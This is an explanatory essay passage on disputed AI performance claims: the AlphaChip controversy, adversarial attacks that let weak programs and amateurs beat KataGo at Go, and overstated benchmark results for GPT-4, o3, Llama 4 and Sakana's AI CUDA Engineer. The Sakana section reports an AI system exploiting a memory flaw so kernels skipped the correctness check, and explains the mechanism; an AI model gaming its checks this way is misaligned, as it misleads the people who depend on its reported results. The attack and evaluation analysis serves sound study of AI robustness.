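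Goldie and colleagues also point out that weak proxies are common in machine learning, and that language models, for example, learn by guessing the next word. But developers judge a language model by how well it does the tasks people want it for. The equivalent test for chip floorplanning is the quality of the finished layout, and AlphaChip mostly lost on that test.

### Markov's meta-analysis and his conflict of interest

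Markov first drew the criticisms together in *The False Dawn* in June 2023, and the magazine *Communications of the ACM* published the article in November 2024. The article reports no new experiments. Markov compares the UCSD study with "Stronger Baselines", the draft that Google had refused to publish, and finds that they agree. He concludes that readers can have no confidence in the *Nature* paper's main claims, and accuses its authors of cherry-picking and misreporting.

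Goldie and colleagues accuse Markov of hiding two conflicts of interest. He co-wrote "Stronger Baselines", but he describes it as the work of "Google Team 2" and leaves his name out of the reference. He was also a senior employee of Synopsys, which sells competing software. The undisclosed authorship is more damaging, because Markov's case depends heavily on separate groups having reached the same conclusion, and readers could not tell that he belonged to one of them.

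Goldie and colleagues also explain why Google had rejected the draft. They quote Jon Orwant's court declaration that an internal committee decided the draft's claims were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". They say they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the draft's version of annealing. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaChip (controversy)*, Chatterjee alleges that people who reported to Dean, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, chaired the committee. Outsiders cannot run the scripts on the TPU blocks, so they cannot tell who is right about the draft.

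Markov's conflict of interest is a good reason to give his article little weight as an independent judgment. It does not affect the UCSD measurements, which other people made and which anyone with the same commercial software can largely repeat. Several outside researchers have already reproduced the UCSD team's annealing results. Markov's accusations of misconduct have much weaker support than his technical points. The evidence shows that the *Nature* paper left out important details and compared its method with weak rivals, but it falls well short of showing fraud.

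Goldie and Mirhoseini have an interest in the outcome too. Wikipedia reports that they have since moved to a spin-off company, Ricursive.

### What *Nature*, the ACM and a court have decided

On 20 September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the paper, warning readers of doubts about its performance claims and announcing an investigation. The next day it retracted Kahng's 2021 commentary. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reports that Kahng had changed his assessment of the work. According to the retraction notice, he changed it because of new information about Google's methods.

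The investigation ended well for Google. Goldie and colleagues quote an April 2024 message from Karl Ziemelis, a senior *Nature* editor, telling them there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 the journal removed its note and published an addendum in which the paper's authors described the use of the commercial tool's rough placement.

The addendum also reported the test on a recent TPU block in which leaving out this placement did no harm. A reader commenting on *Updates Spark Uproar*, a late 2024 news article in Communications of the ACM, objected that the block was so sparsely filled, at about 24%, that it might be hard to produce a poor layout. The objection was fair at the time, but the UCSD team's later test supported the same conclusion as Google's.

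*Nature*'s editors saw no need to correct or retract the paper. Their decision does not show how AlphaChip compares with Cadence's tool or with properly configured annealing, and outsiders still do not have the TPU blocks.

In December 2024 the ACM's editor-in-chief, James Larus, publicly invited Dean and his co-authors to submit their technical response for peer review. The ACM has since attached an expression of concern to Markov's article. The notice, as quoted on Wikipedia, announces an investigation into "the content and transparency of disclosure for this article". Wikipedia reports no outcome as of 2026.

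Chatterjee's lawsuit, *Satrajit Chatterjee v. Google, Inc* (2023), also has no known outcome. Wikipedia's account of the case ends with Google's failed attempt to have it thrown out. The Star reported that Judge Frederick Chung tentatively ruled in July 2023 that the claims of wrongful termination and retaliation could proceed. Google had argued that Chatterjee's complaints were an internal personnel matter, and the judge answered that this assumes a personnel matter can never also be a report of unlawful conduct (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). Google had earlier won dismissal of some other claims.

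When deciding whether a case may proceed, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence of fraud. Goldie and colleagues cite a sworn statement from the case that Chatterjee told a Google investigator he suspected fraud but had no evidence. A trial would mainly be about why Google fired him. He could win even if AlphaChip works as advertised, as long as he had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

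### Why the sides still disagree

The dispute resembles the experimenter's regress, in which a replication counts as competent only if it finds the disputed effect. Goldie and colleagues say that another team at Google reproduced the *Nature* results before the company released its code. Critics give this little weight because the team worked for Google and the main test blocks are secret. Goldie and colleagues reject the 2023 study because its set-up differed from theirs. The new tests remove most of those differences, but anyone sure that AlphaChip works can still object to the 256 collectors or the academic 7-nanometre process. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful published reproduction by outsiders.

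The UCSD team's result on Google's public Ariane could partly resolve the dispute, because it shows that the team's set-up can reproduce a result Google published. Weber's critics made the same kind of check when they fed pulses of known energy into their gravitational-wave detectors. Someone who accepts the UCSD team's check should also accept that AlphaChip does not match human experts on the harder public designs. AlphaChip may still beat the experts on TPU blocks, which Google developed it for and pre-trained it on.

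Google could settle most of this dispute by running AlphaChip on public designs. It would choose its own pre-training and computing power, so nobody could say it had used the program badly. The two sides would agree beforehand on the designs, the number of runs, and how much weight to give power, timing and wire length. Specialists in each rival method would run it, and an outside group would route and measure all the layouts. Some of the designs should be new, because Google has not released the blocks it used to pre-train AlphaChip, and they might include public designs.

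Google's researchers have published results for Ariane and for designs from a 2015 contest, but Markov notes that the contest designs have only a few macros each. When Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmark results in 2024, it supplied none. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University told the magazine that if AlphaChip works, Google could run the benchmarks and astonish everyone. According to Wikipedia, Google had still not published such benchmark results as of 2026.

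If AlphaChip lost, Google could still say it does better on TPU blocks. To test that, outsiders would need at least one of the five blocks from the *Nature* paper and the layout Google's engineers made for it.

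## Go programs that beat champions and lose to weak players, 2022 to 2026

Anyone can download the Go program KataGo and play it as often as they like, whereas outsiders cannot test AlphaChip on Google's own chip designs. AlphaGo's matches in 2016 and 2017 had convinced nearly everyone that the best programs play Go better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. That program won almost every game against KataGo, even though beginners can beat it. A strong amateur then studied its games and learned to beat KataGo without a computer's help. Go players and researchers have since argued over whether the first wins counted and whether anyone should still call Go programs superhuman.

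### Capturing, passing and scoring

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Players call a group dead if its owner can no longer save it.

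A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them. If they disagree, they can resume play to settle it. Programs can't easily reach such an agreement, so programmers often score computer games by the Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone still on the board as alive. Each player gets a point for each of their stones, and for each empty point in a region that touches only their colour. If Black surrounds an area but leaves one dead white stone in it, Black gets nothing for the empty points connected to that stone.

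### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu released KataGo in 2019. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned by playing against itself. Given a position, its neural network produces a policy, which is a probability for each possible move, and a value, which is an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo can play a move straight from the policy or first search through possible continuations.

The search works in small steps. Each step follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position. A visit is one such step, so a program that uses 4,096 visits examines about 4,096 positions before it moves. At each point in the line where it is KataGo's turn, the search follows the move with the highest total of

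average value + α × *p* × √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*)

Here *p* is the policy's probability for the move, *N* is the number of positions the search has examined from this point on, *n* is the number it has examined after this move, and α is a constant. The second part is a bonus for promising moves that the search has not examined much.

Suppose α is 1 and *N* is 101. One move has an average value of 0.60, a probability of 0.5 and 80 examined positions, so its total is 0.60 + 0.06 = 0.66. Another has an average value of 0.55, a probability of 0.3 and 15 examined positions, so its total is 0.55 + 0.19 = 0.74, and the search follows it next. A move with a probability of 0.001 gets a bonus of at most 0.01, and the search may not try it for thousands of visits. Search can therefore correct many of the network's mistakes, but it has trouble when the network gives the right move a very low probability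 or evaluates the positions that follow incorrectly.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked plays as well as a weak professional when it uses no search, and better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits of search. With 512 visits, they put its rating at about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top human. They based these estimates on a series of matches between programs, starting with one that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. This method assumes that a program that beats a stronger opponent will also beat a weaker one, which was not true of every player.

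### Training a program against one opponent

A player's exploitability is how much better the best possible opponent would do against that player than against perfect play. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1, and each side plays Black half the time, nobody can average more than 0 against perfect play. An opponent that wins 72% of its games against a player averages 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44, so that player's exploitability is at least 0.44 out of a maximum of 1.

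Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to compute the best possible opponent against a given program. A successful attack therefore establishes only a minimum for the program's exploitability, and a failed one may just mean that the attackers did not search hard enough. In theory, an idealised form of self-play eventually produces a player that cannot be exploited. Practical self-play has no such guarantee, but it had worked so well in Go that a serious weakness seemed unlikely.

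To look for one, Wang and colleagues had their program, the attacker, play a frozen copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. The attacker started with a random network and learned only from its own moves, so that it would not just imitate KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but could not look inside the network.

The attacker also needed a different kind of search. KataGo's search models the opponent as choosing moves the way KataGo does. On KataGo's turns, the attacker's search instead sampled moves from the probabilities given by KataGo's network. This predicts KataGo's play well when KataGo doesn't search, but underestimates its strength when it does. A second version of the attacker ran KataGo's whole search at each of KataGo's simulated turns. If KataGo used 100 visits, the attacker's search needed about 100 times as much computation,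 so Wang and colleagues used this version only for limited tests.

A random player would lose every game to the full KataGo and learn very little. The attacker therefore began by playing an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games. In the later and more successful attack, it played 11 versions that used no search, then played the strongest of them with increasing amounts of search, up to 131,072 visits.

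### A win on a technicality

In the first version of the paper, from November 2022, the attacker took a small corner of the board and scattered weak stones over the rest, which KataGo controlled. KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and KataGo passed. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the attacker scored its corner, while KataGo got nothing for the empty points around the scattered stones. The attacker won 999 of 1,000 games this way when KataGo played without search.

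When the Reddit user xutw21 posted the paper on a machine-learning forum, many Go players objected that KataGo had really won, because the scattered stones were dead and players in a human game would have removed them. One commenter, who claimed the high amateur rank of 6 dan, called the work worthless and an insult to the Go community. Another, posting as KellinPelrine, suspected that the attack exploited how the rules were written down rather than any weakness in KataGo. Kellin Pelrine later joined the project as its Go expert.

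Adam Gleave replied that KataGo had trained under nearly the same rules. Its training rules differ from Tromp-Taylor in that a player need not capture dead stones inside "pass-alive" territory, which its owner would keep even by passing every turn. KataGo's territory in the disputed games did not qualify, because an opponent with unlimited free moves could have captured the stones around it. KataGo had therefore lost under the rules it trained on. Wang and colleagues had also turned off the optional features that make KataGo pass earlier to please human opponents.

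Gleave's argument persuaded some critics. In a LessWrong discussion, *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, one commenter claimed the attack worked only because the researchers had changed the rules, then looked up the definition of pass-alive and wrote, "the authors are right, I am wrong". Others pointed out that KataGo stopped passing when it had more time to search, which would make no sense if it were playing by different rules.

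The wins therefore counted under the test's rules, but they did not show that KataGo loses at Go as people play it. KataGo was also using very little search. In the first version of the paper, the attacker won 54% of games against KataGo at 64 visits, a level described as near-superhuman, but fewer than 10% at 128. According to the LessWrong discussion, Wu tried the published positions and found that KataGo would not pass after even a tiny search. In the 2023 version, the attacker with its ordinary search won only 15% of games against KataGo at 8 visits, and with either kind of search it could not beat KataGo at 32.

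Wu nevertheless thought the research was good, and he gave the Reddit users other examples of the same problem. Several programs had misjudged a complicated opening called the flying dagger because they had rarely played it in training, and experienced players could beat them with it. KataGo avoided this only because he had added the opening to its training by hand. He thought self-play training makes a program superhuman in positions like those it trained on, but not necessarily in others. He asked whether training KataGo on the attack positions would protect it in general, or only until someone slightly changed the attack.

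### The ring attack

Wang and colleagues next changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass while it had any legal move outside its own secure territory. The old attacker then lost all 1,600 test games. The researchers trained a new attacker against the altered KataGo, and this attacker found a method that does not depend on the scoring rules.

The new attacker first places a small group inside an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group with a chain of stones that eventually forms a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring and gradually fills its liberties. KataGo could easily save the ring, usually by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. Its network often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture. In a game described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker starts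 the encirclement on move 74, and KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin until move 189.

The paper calls this the cyclic attack. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the altered KataGo playing without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 games when the program used 4,096 visits, well above the level at which KataGo outplays professionals. The attacker also won 97% of 1,000 games against the normal KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the change to the passing rule had not created the weakness. The 2023 version of the paper replaced "Professional-Level" in the title with "Superhuman".

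More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it used 10 million. With so few games, the true rate at 10 million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. KataGo also ran its search in 1,024 parallel threads in those games, which makes it slightly weaker than it would be with the same number of visits and fewer threads. However, 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had made its losing move after a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

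The attack needed a lot of computing, though only about 14% as much as KataGo's own training. A version that used half that amount already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

Wu offered an explanation for the weakness in a comment below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post from early 2023. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. The network might count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. If a line of stones has five liberties, the total stops at five when it reaches the end of the line. In a ring, the total could keep going around, so the same five liberties would count as ten and then fifteen. The network would then judge a group to be safe when it was about to die.

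Wu was a little more than 70% confident that something like this was happening. When he edited a position to break the ring but kept the surrounding stones, KataGo usually evaluated it correctly. He estimated that such large rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training put little pressure on KataGo to learn a better way of counting. Wang and colleagues found some support for Wu's explanation when they compared two positions that differed by one stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The network processed both positions similarly through its 25th layer, but parts of the 26th layer responded very differently.

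### A human winner and a weak attacker

Pelrine, a strong amateur but not a professional, learned the method from the attacker's game records. Playing without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, which was then the strongest program available on the online Go server KGS and was run by people with no connection to the researchers. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when they used 100,000 visits per move.

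Wang and colleagues also tested their attacker on other programs without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, the program with the 20 wins over professionals. These rates are low, but the attacker's search still modeled its opponent as KataGo. It used the same ring in the games it won. Other people have since used the method to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and the Chinese program FineArt. Several Go programs that learned in similar ways therefore share the weakness. Nobody has publicly tested AlphaGo for it, since DeepMind never released the program.

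The attacker plays badly. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it in two games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It then played more than 2,300 games against the public in a month on the Go server KGS and finished with a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at some disadvantage against people because its search predicted their moves as if they were KataGo, but nothing suggests that it would have beaten competent players without it.

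These results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. The Elo scale cannot represent this, because it gives each player a single number. A player who wins 95.7% of games should have a rating about 540 points higher than the opponent's, so the attacker would be rated far above KataGo and should almost never lose to a human. Ratings predict results well among players who play in roughly normal ways, but can be completely wrong for a player who specialises in beating one opponent.

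### Three attempts at a repair

In mid-December 2022, Wu began to repair KataGo by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original attacker in all 50 test games at only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

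Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested Wu's repair after more training and tried two other repairs. Several of these researchers had also worked on the original attack. The table shows how often new attackers beat each repaired program. The last column compares the computing used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it was based on, with the computing used to train its target.

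| Repaired program | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compared with the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
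| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Program with a vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack, which was new, exploited Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position. The attacker set up a situation in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason and needed to capture one stone back, but the rule prohibited the recapture. One of the attacker's dead groups then came back to life. This happened even though the rule was built into KataGo and its network received a list of the prohibited moves. The attack worked much less well when KataGo searched for longer.

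In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero in 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, starting from one of the older ones. It used a larger, more oblong ring and produced the May 2024 results in the table. To a human, the new rings look much like the old ones and are just as easy to defend against. This answered Wu's question from 2022, at least for the amount of training he had used. Training on the known attacks protected KataGo well against those attacks, but not against variations on them.

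The second repair automated this contest. Tseng and colleagues trained a copy of KataGo against the latest attacker, trained the attacker against the improved copy, and repeated the process nine times. In each round the copy played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to keep its normal play from getting worse. The final copy won most of its games against every earlier attacker, but it still lost 42% of games to the last attacker at 65,536 visits.

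They also trained a new attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the repair protected against an attack trained with little computing if the program had time to search. When both used 4,096 visits, the original KataGo beat the final copy in 66% of games, so the extra training had made the final copy weaker in normal play. The process was also slow, because training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

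In the third repair, Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's explanation by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly instead of passing information from neighbour to neighbour. They trained it from scratch by self-play until they judged it equal to the best humans at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals. But it lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original ring attacker, even though that attacker had never trained against it, and 78% at 65,536 visits to an adapted attacker.

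The convolutional network is therefore not the only cause of the weakness, though it could make it worse. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions that expose its mistakes. The transformer result is weaker evidence about how much computing an attack needs, because this attacker, unlike the others, had used more computing than its opponent, mostly in its earlier training against KataGo.

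Some repair could still work despite the three failures. Stopping a known attack took few resources each time, so training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually stop new ones too. The newest KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024. They did not test the larger and stronger networks that Wu was starting to release then, so their results do not show whether later versions have the same weakness. A good score against the old attackers would not settle the question, because the May 2024 version also did well against them before it lost to a new one. A convincing test would involve training new attackers against the current version, preferably with more computing than before.

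### Whether Go programs are superhuman

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that if strong human players can beat the best programs, the programs are not superhuman. One commenter objected that the credit belongs to a computer, which had needed about 7% to 14% of KataGo's training budget to find the method. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and their wins still count. This is a good reply because Pelrine chose his own moves under normal playing conditions, and a match does not usually require players to discover all their ideas themselves.

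The objection is stronger as a point about fairness. The attacker played about a million games against an opponent that could not learn. Nobody has ever been able to practise against a copy of a human champion that could not learn, and such a copy might have strange weaknesses too. A human champion who lost to the same trick twice would probably watch for it in the third game.

Even weak players would avoid KataGo's mistake. Tseng and colleagues base a proposed standard on this, called human robustness. It supposes an all-knowing observer who can hand any of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill, who gets no hint about what is coming. The program is human-robust if the person would never consistently and deliberately do much better than the program. All the programs they tested failed, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could save the ring of stones almost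 every time. This is a demanding test of worst-case performance, and a program can fail it and still beat every professional in ordinary games.

AlphaGo's developers had never shown that it met such a standard. Its matches showed that it could beat the best professionals when they played as well as they knew how, and the ring attack does not change those results. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. The claim that the best programs outplay professionals in ordinary play is still well supported. But many people had taken it to mean that no human could beat these programs, which Pelrine disproved.

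What counts as ordinary play can also change once an attack is public. Suppose a program beats 99% of opponents who play normally but only 10% of those who know the ring attack. If one opponent in five learns the attack, the program's overall win rate falls from 99% to about 81% (0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 10%), although the program has not changed.

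## Exam percentiles and benchmark records, 2023 to 2026

Go programs beat champions in public matches before anyone found the ring attack. Claims about large language models more often rest on exam or benchmark scores that the developer measured itself. Outsiders examined four such scores from 2023 to 2025 and found that each gave an exaggerated picture, for a different reason. The models kept improving, and one has since solved almost everything in the hardest part of one disputed test.

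### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the model's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for US lawyers, as 298 out of 400, and put this at about the 90th percentile. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, at about the 10th percentile.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find the source of the 90th-percentile figure. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI's report cites no source for this one. The researchers who ran the test mentioned only a chart "from a recent exam administration". The most likely match is a chart for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

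February test takers are an unusual group because most of them failed the exam in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 test takers were repeating the exam. Repeaters do much worse than first-time takers, with pass rates of 35% and 62% respectively in February 2023.

Martínez kept GPT-4's score of 298 and changed the comparison group. The percentiles for July came from an older Illinois chart. No chart covers first-time takers alone, so Martínez assumed that their scores follow a bell curve and estimated the average and spread from official averages, score distributions and pass rates. To compare GPT-4 with qualified lawyers, Martínez then removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common passing score.

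| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 45th percentile follows from the estimates for first-time takers. About 31% of them score below 270 and 62% score below 298. Of every 100 people, then, 69 pass, and 31 of those 69 score lower than GPT-4, which is 45%. (The paper's abstract says 48%, which is its figure for a score of 300.)

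GPT-4's multiple-choice score on the bar exam is reliable. When Martínez repeated that half of the test 50 times, GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct, compared with 75.7% in the original test. The essay score is more doubtful because it depends on who grades the essays. The original researchers, some of them lawyers, compared GPT-4's essays with good answers that Maryland had published, but did not report using the official grading guide or having trained as bar examiners. At first they also knew which essays were GPT-4's. They later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose grades were at least as high, so the original graders probably didn't favour GPT-4 by much. But if the essays deserved only 9 points fewer, GPT-4 would fall from the 62nd percentile of first-time takers to about the 52nd.

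The prompt also mattered, but a poor one could make GPT-4's score too low rather than too high. GPT-4 answered 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly after a one-line instruction, and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples. The better prompt would have added about 6 points to the score OpenAI reported.

According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. Both sides agree that GPT-4 very probably passed, since 298 is 28 points above the usual passing score. GPT-3.5 would have failed by a wide margin, so the improvement was large. But the 90% figure compared GPT-4 mostly with people who had already failed once. The 62nd percentile more fairly reflects how it compares with aspiring lawyers. Even the comparison with people who passed is weak evidence of legal skill, because they had no reason to aim much higher than a pass.

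### o3's score on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024 and said the model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems. The previous best was 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April, in which the released model solved about 10% of the problems.

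The gap may have come from changes to the model or from the computing budget for each question. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI had tuned the public version for chat and product use, and that it ran with less computing power than the December version. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, but the higher score became the headline.

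The third possible cause is a difference in the questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. This probably explains only part of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180 and o3 had failed the other 110, it would still have scored 45/290, or about 16%.

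The rest of the gap would then come from the model, the budget or chance. Separating the effects of model and budget would require running both versions of o3 with both budgets on the same problems, but outsiders could not run the December version. Epoch AI's own limits may also have held some models back. In November 2025 it raised the limit on how much text a model could use per problem tenfold, because models were increasingly reaching it.

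OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. Under their agreement, Epoch AI could not reveal OpenAI's involvement without its permission, which came only shortly before the o3 announcement. When Epoch AI announced the partnership, it did not explain who owned the problems or could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that an AI company was paying.

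In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Romer quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who confirmed on Reddit that OpenAI had the dataset and added, "We haven't yet independently verified their 25% claim". A developer with the answers could train on them or keep adjusting the model's settings until the score rose. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on them. The drop to 10% is not evidence of it either, since changes to the model and the budget could explain the drop.

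If a model does much better on the problems whose solutions its developer holds than on the 50 whose solutions were withheld, it has probably benefited from those solutions. But 50 problems can reveal only a large difference. For a model that solves 25% of them, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the score could be 12 points too high or too low by chance.

Epoch AI's later disclosures were clearer. When it tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, it stated alongside the results that xAI had paid for the evaluation. Grok 4 scored 2% on the hardest problems.

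### Speed-ups from a faulty scoring program

Sakana AI, an Nvidia-backed start-up, announced the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. The system uses language models to write kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. It writes many versions, tests them and builds on the ones that score best. Sakana said the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

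Users on X tried the kernels within days. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a bug in Sakana's code. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, the exploit let a kernel avoid the correctness check.

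Such a fault can produce a huge apparent speed-up. Suppose the scoring program first runs a trusted kernel, which takes 10 milliseconds and leaves its answer in memory. A new kernel that does no calculation and returns that stored answer in 0.1 milliseconds looks correct and 100 times faster. A system that keeps the highest-scoring kernels will keep this one over any that does the calculation. The scoring program could prevent this by erasing the memory between runs and changing the inputs.

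The weakness resembles the one in AlphaChip's proxy cost, but it was much easier to expose because Sakana had published its kernels. In a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), Sakana thanked a user called main_horse for testing the kernels. The company said that the exploit affected only some cases, so some of the speed-ups may have been real. Clark (2025) reported the fault in *Import AI 401* but still expected at least one AI-optimised kernel to be in wide use by the end of the year.

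Any developer who lets a system optimise against an automatic score runs the same risk. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of attempts by AI agents to speed up code, including graphics kernels. It uses separate tasks, hidden from the agents, to check whether a better score meant better code. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that the problem is worst when a model can write and run code during its own test, because it then has so many ways to affect the scoring.

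### Llama 4 and the best of 27 versions

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site converts the votes into ratings like those in chess. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high LMArena rating earned by an experimental version that it had tuned for conversation. GizmoTechGuru reports that Meta admitted that month to promoting scores for a model that differed from the one developers could use.

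A developer who reads that a model ranks near the top expects the released version to be that same model. The simplest check is to put the released version through the same vote. Meta's preparations also raised a problem that would have remained even if Meta had released the exact model it tested.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. A few companies could test many versions this way and withhold the scores they did not like. This inflates the published rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests two equally good versions, and luck makes each rating 10 points too high or 10 points too low with equal probability. If the company always publishes the higher rating, that rating will be 10 points too high three-quarters of the time and 10 points too low the rest of the time, which averages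 to 5 points too high.

The effect grows with more versions. Suppose 27 versions all have a true rating of 1,300, and their measured ratings vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the 27 will on average score about 1,320. In a chess-style rating system, a 20-point lead should mean winning about 53% of votes. This is a small advantage, but it can move a model up several places when the top models are close together.

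Some of the gain would be real if the versions differed in quality. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the measurement error. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, and the best of 27 will score about 28 points above average. Half of that lead reflects a better model and half reflects luck. New votes on the chosen version would remove the half due to luck if the site did not count the old votes.

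A higher score on LMArena may still not mean a better model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. A developer with this data can train a model on the kinds of questions visitors ask. In the study's experiments, training on more of this data improved results by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions. The paper treats this as overfitting, meaning that the models get better at this contest but not at answering questions in general.

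### What published human baselines leave out

Most benchmarks fall somewhere between LMArena, which compares models only with one another, and the bar exam, which at least came with thousands of human scores. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist of good practice and concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims of superhuman performance.

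*HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks that mostly test how well models understand images. Only 49 report a human baseline, and 47 of those give a score. Only one of the 49 reports how much time people had, and only one reports their screen resolution. A person who fails to read small print in a photograph may have had a poor screen or too little time, so in most of these benchmarks nobody can tell whether a model's lead reflects better perception.

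Kelly and colleagues report that the human raters for *Humanity's First Exam* had no time limit and could use only pen and paper or a plain notepad. The models had no tools either. The paper also shows how much the selection of questions can change a human baseline. The raters scored 90.8% on the 136 questions that survived the filtering, but 80.3% on all 315 candidate questions.

The mix of questions also affects the comparison, because people did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions and best on visual ones, while the models did the opposite. A test maker could therefore favour either side by adding more questions of one kind, even if every question were fair.

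### Records and reliability in 2026

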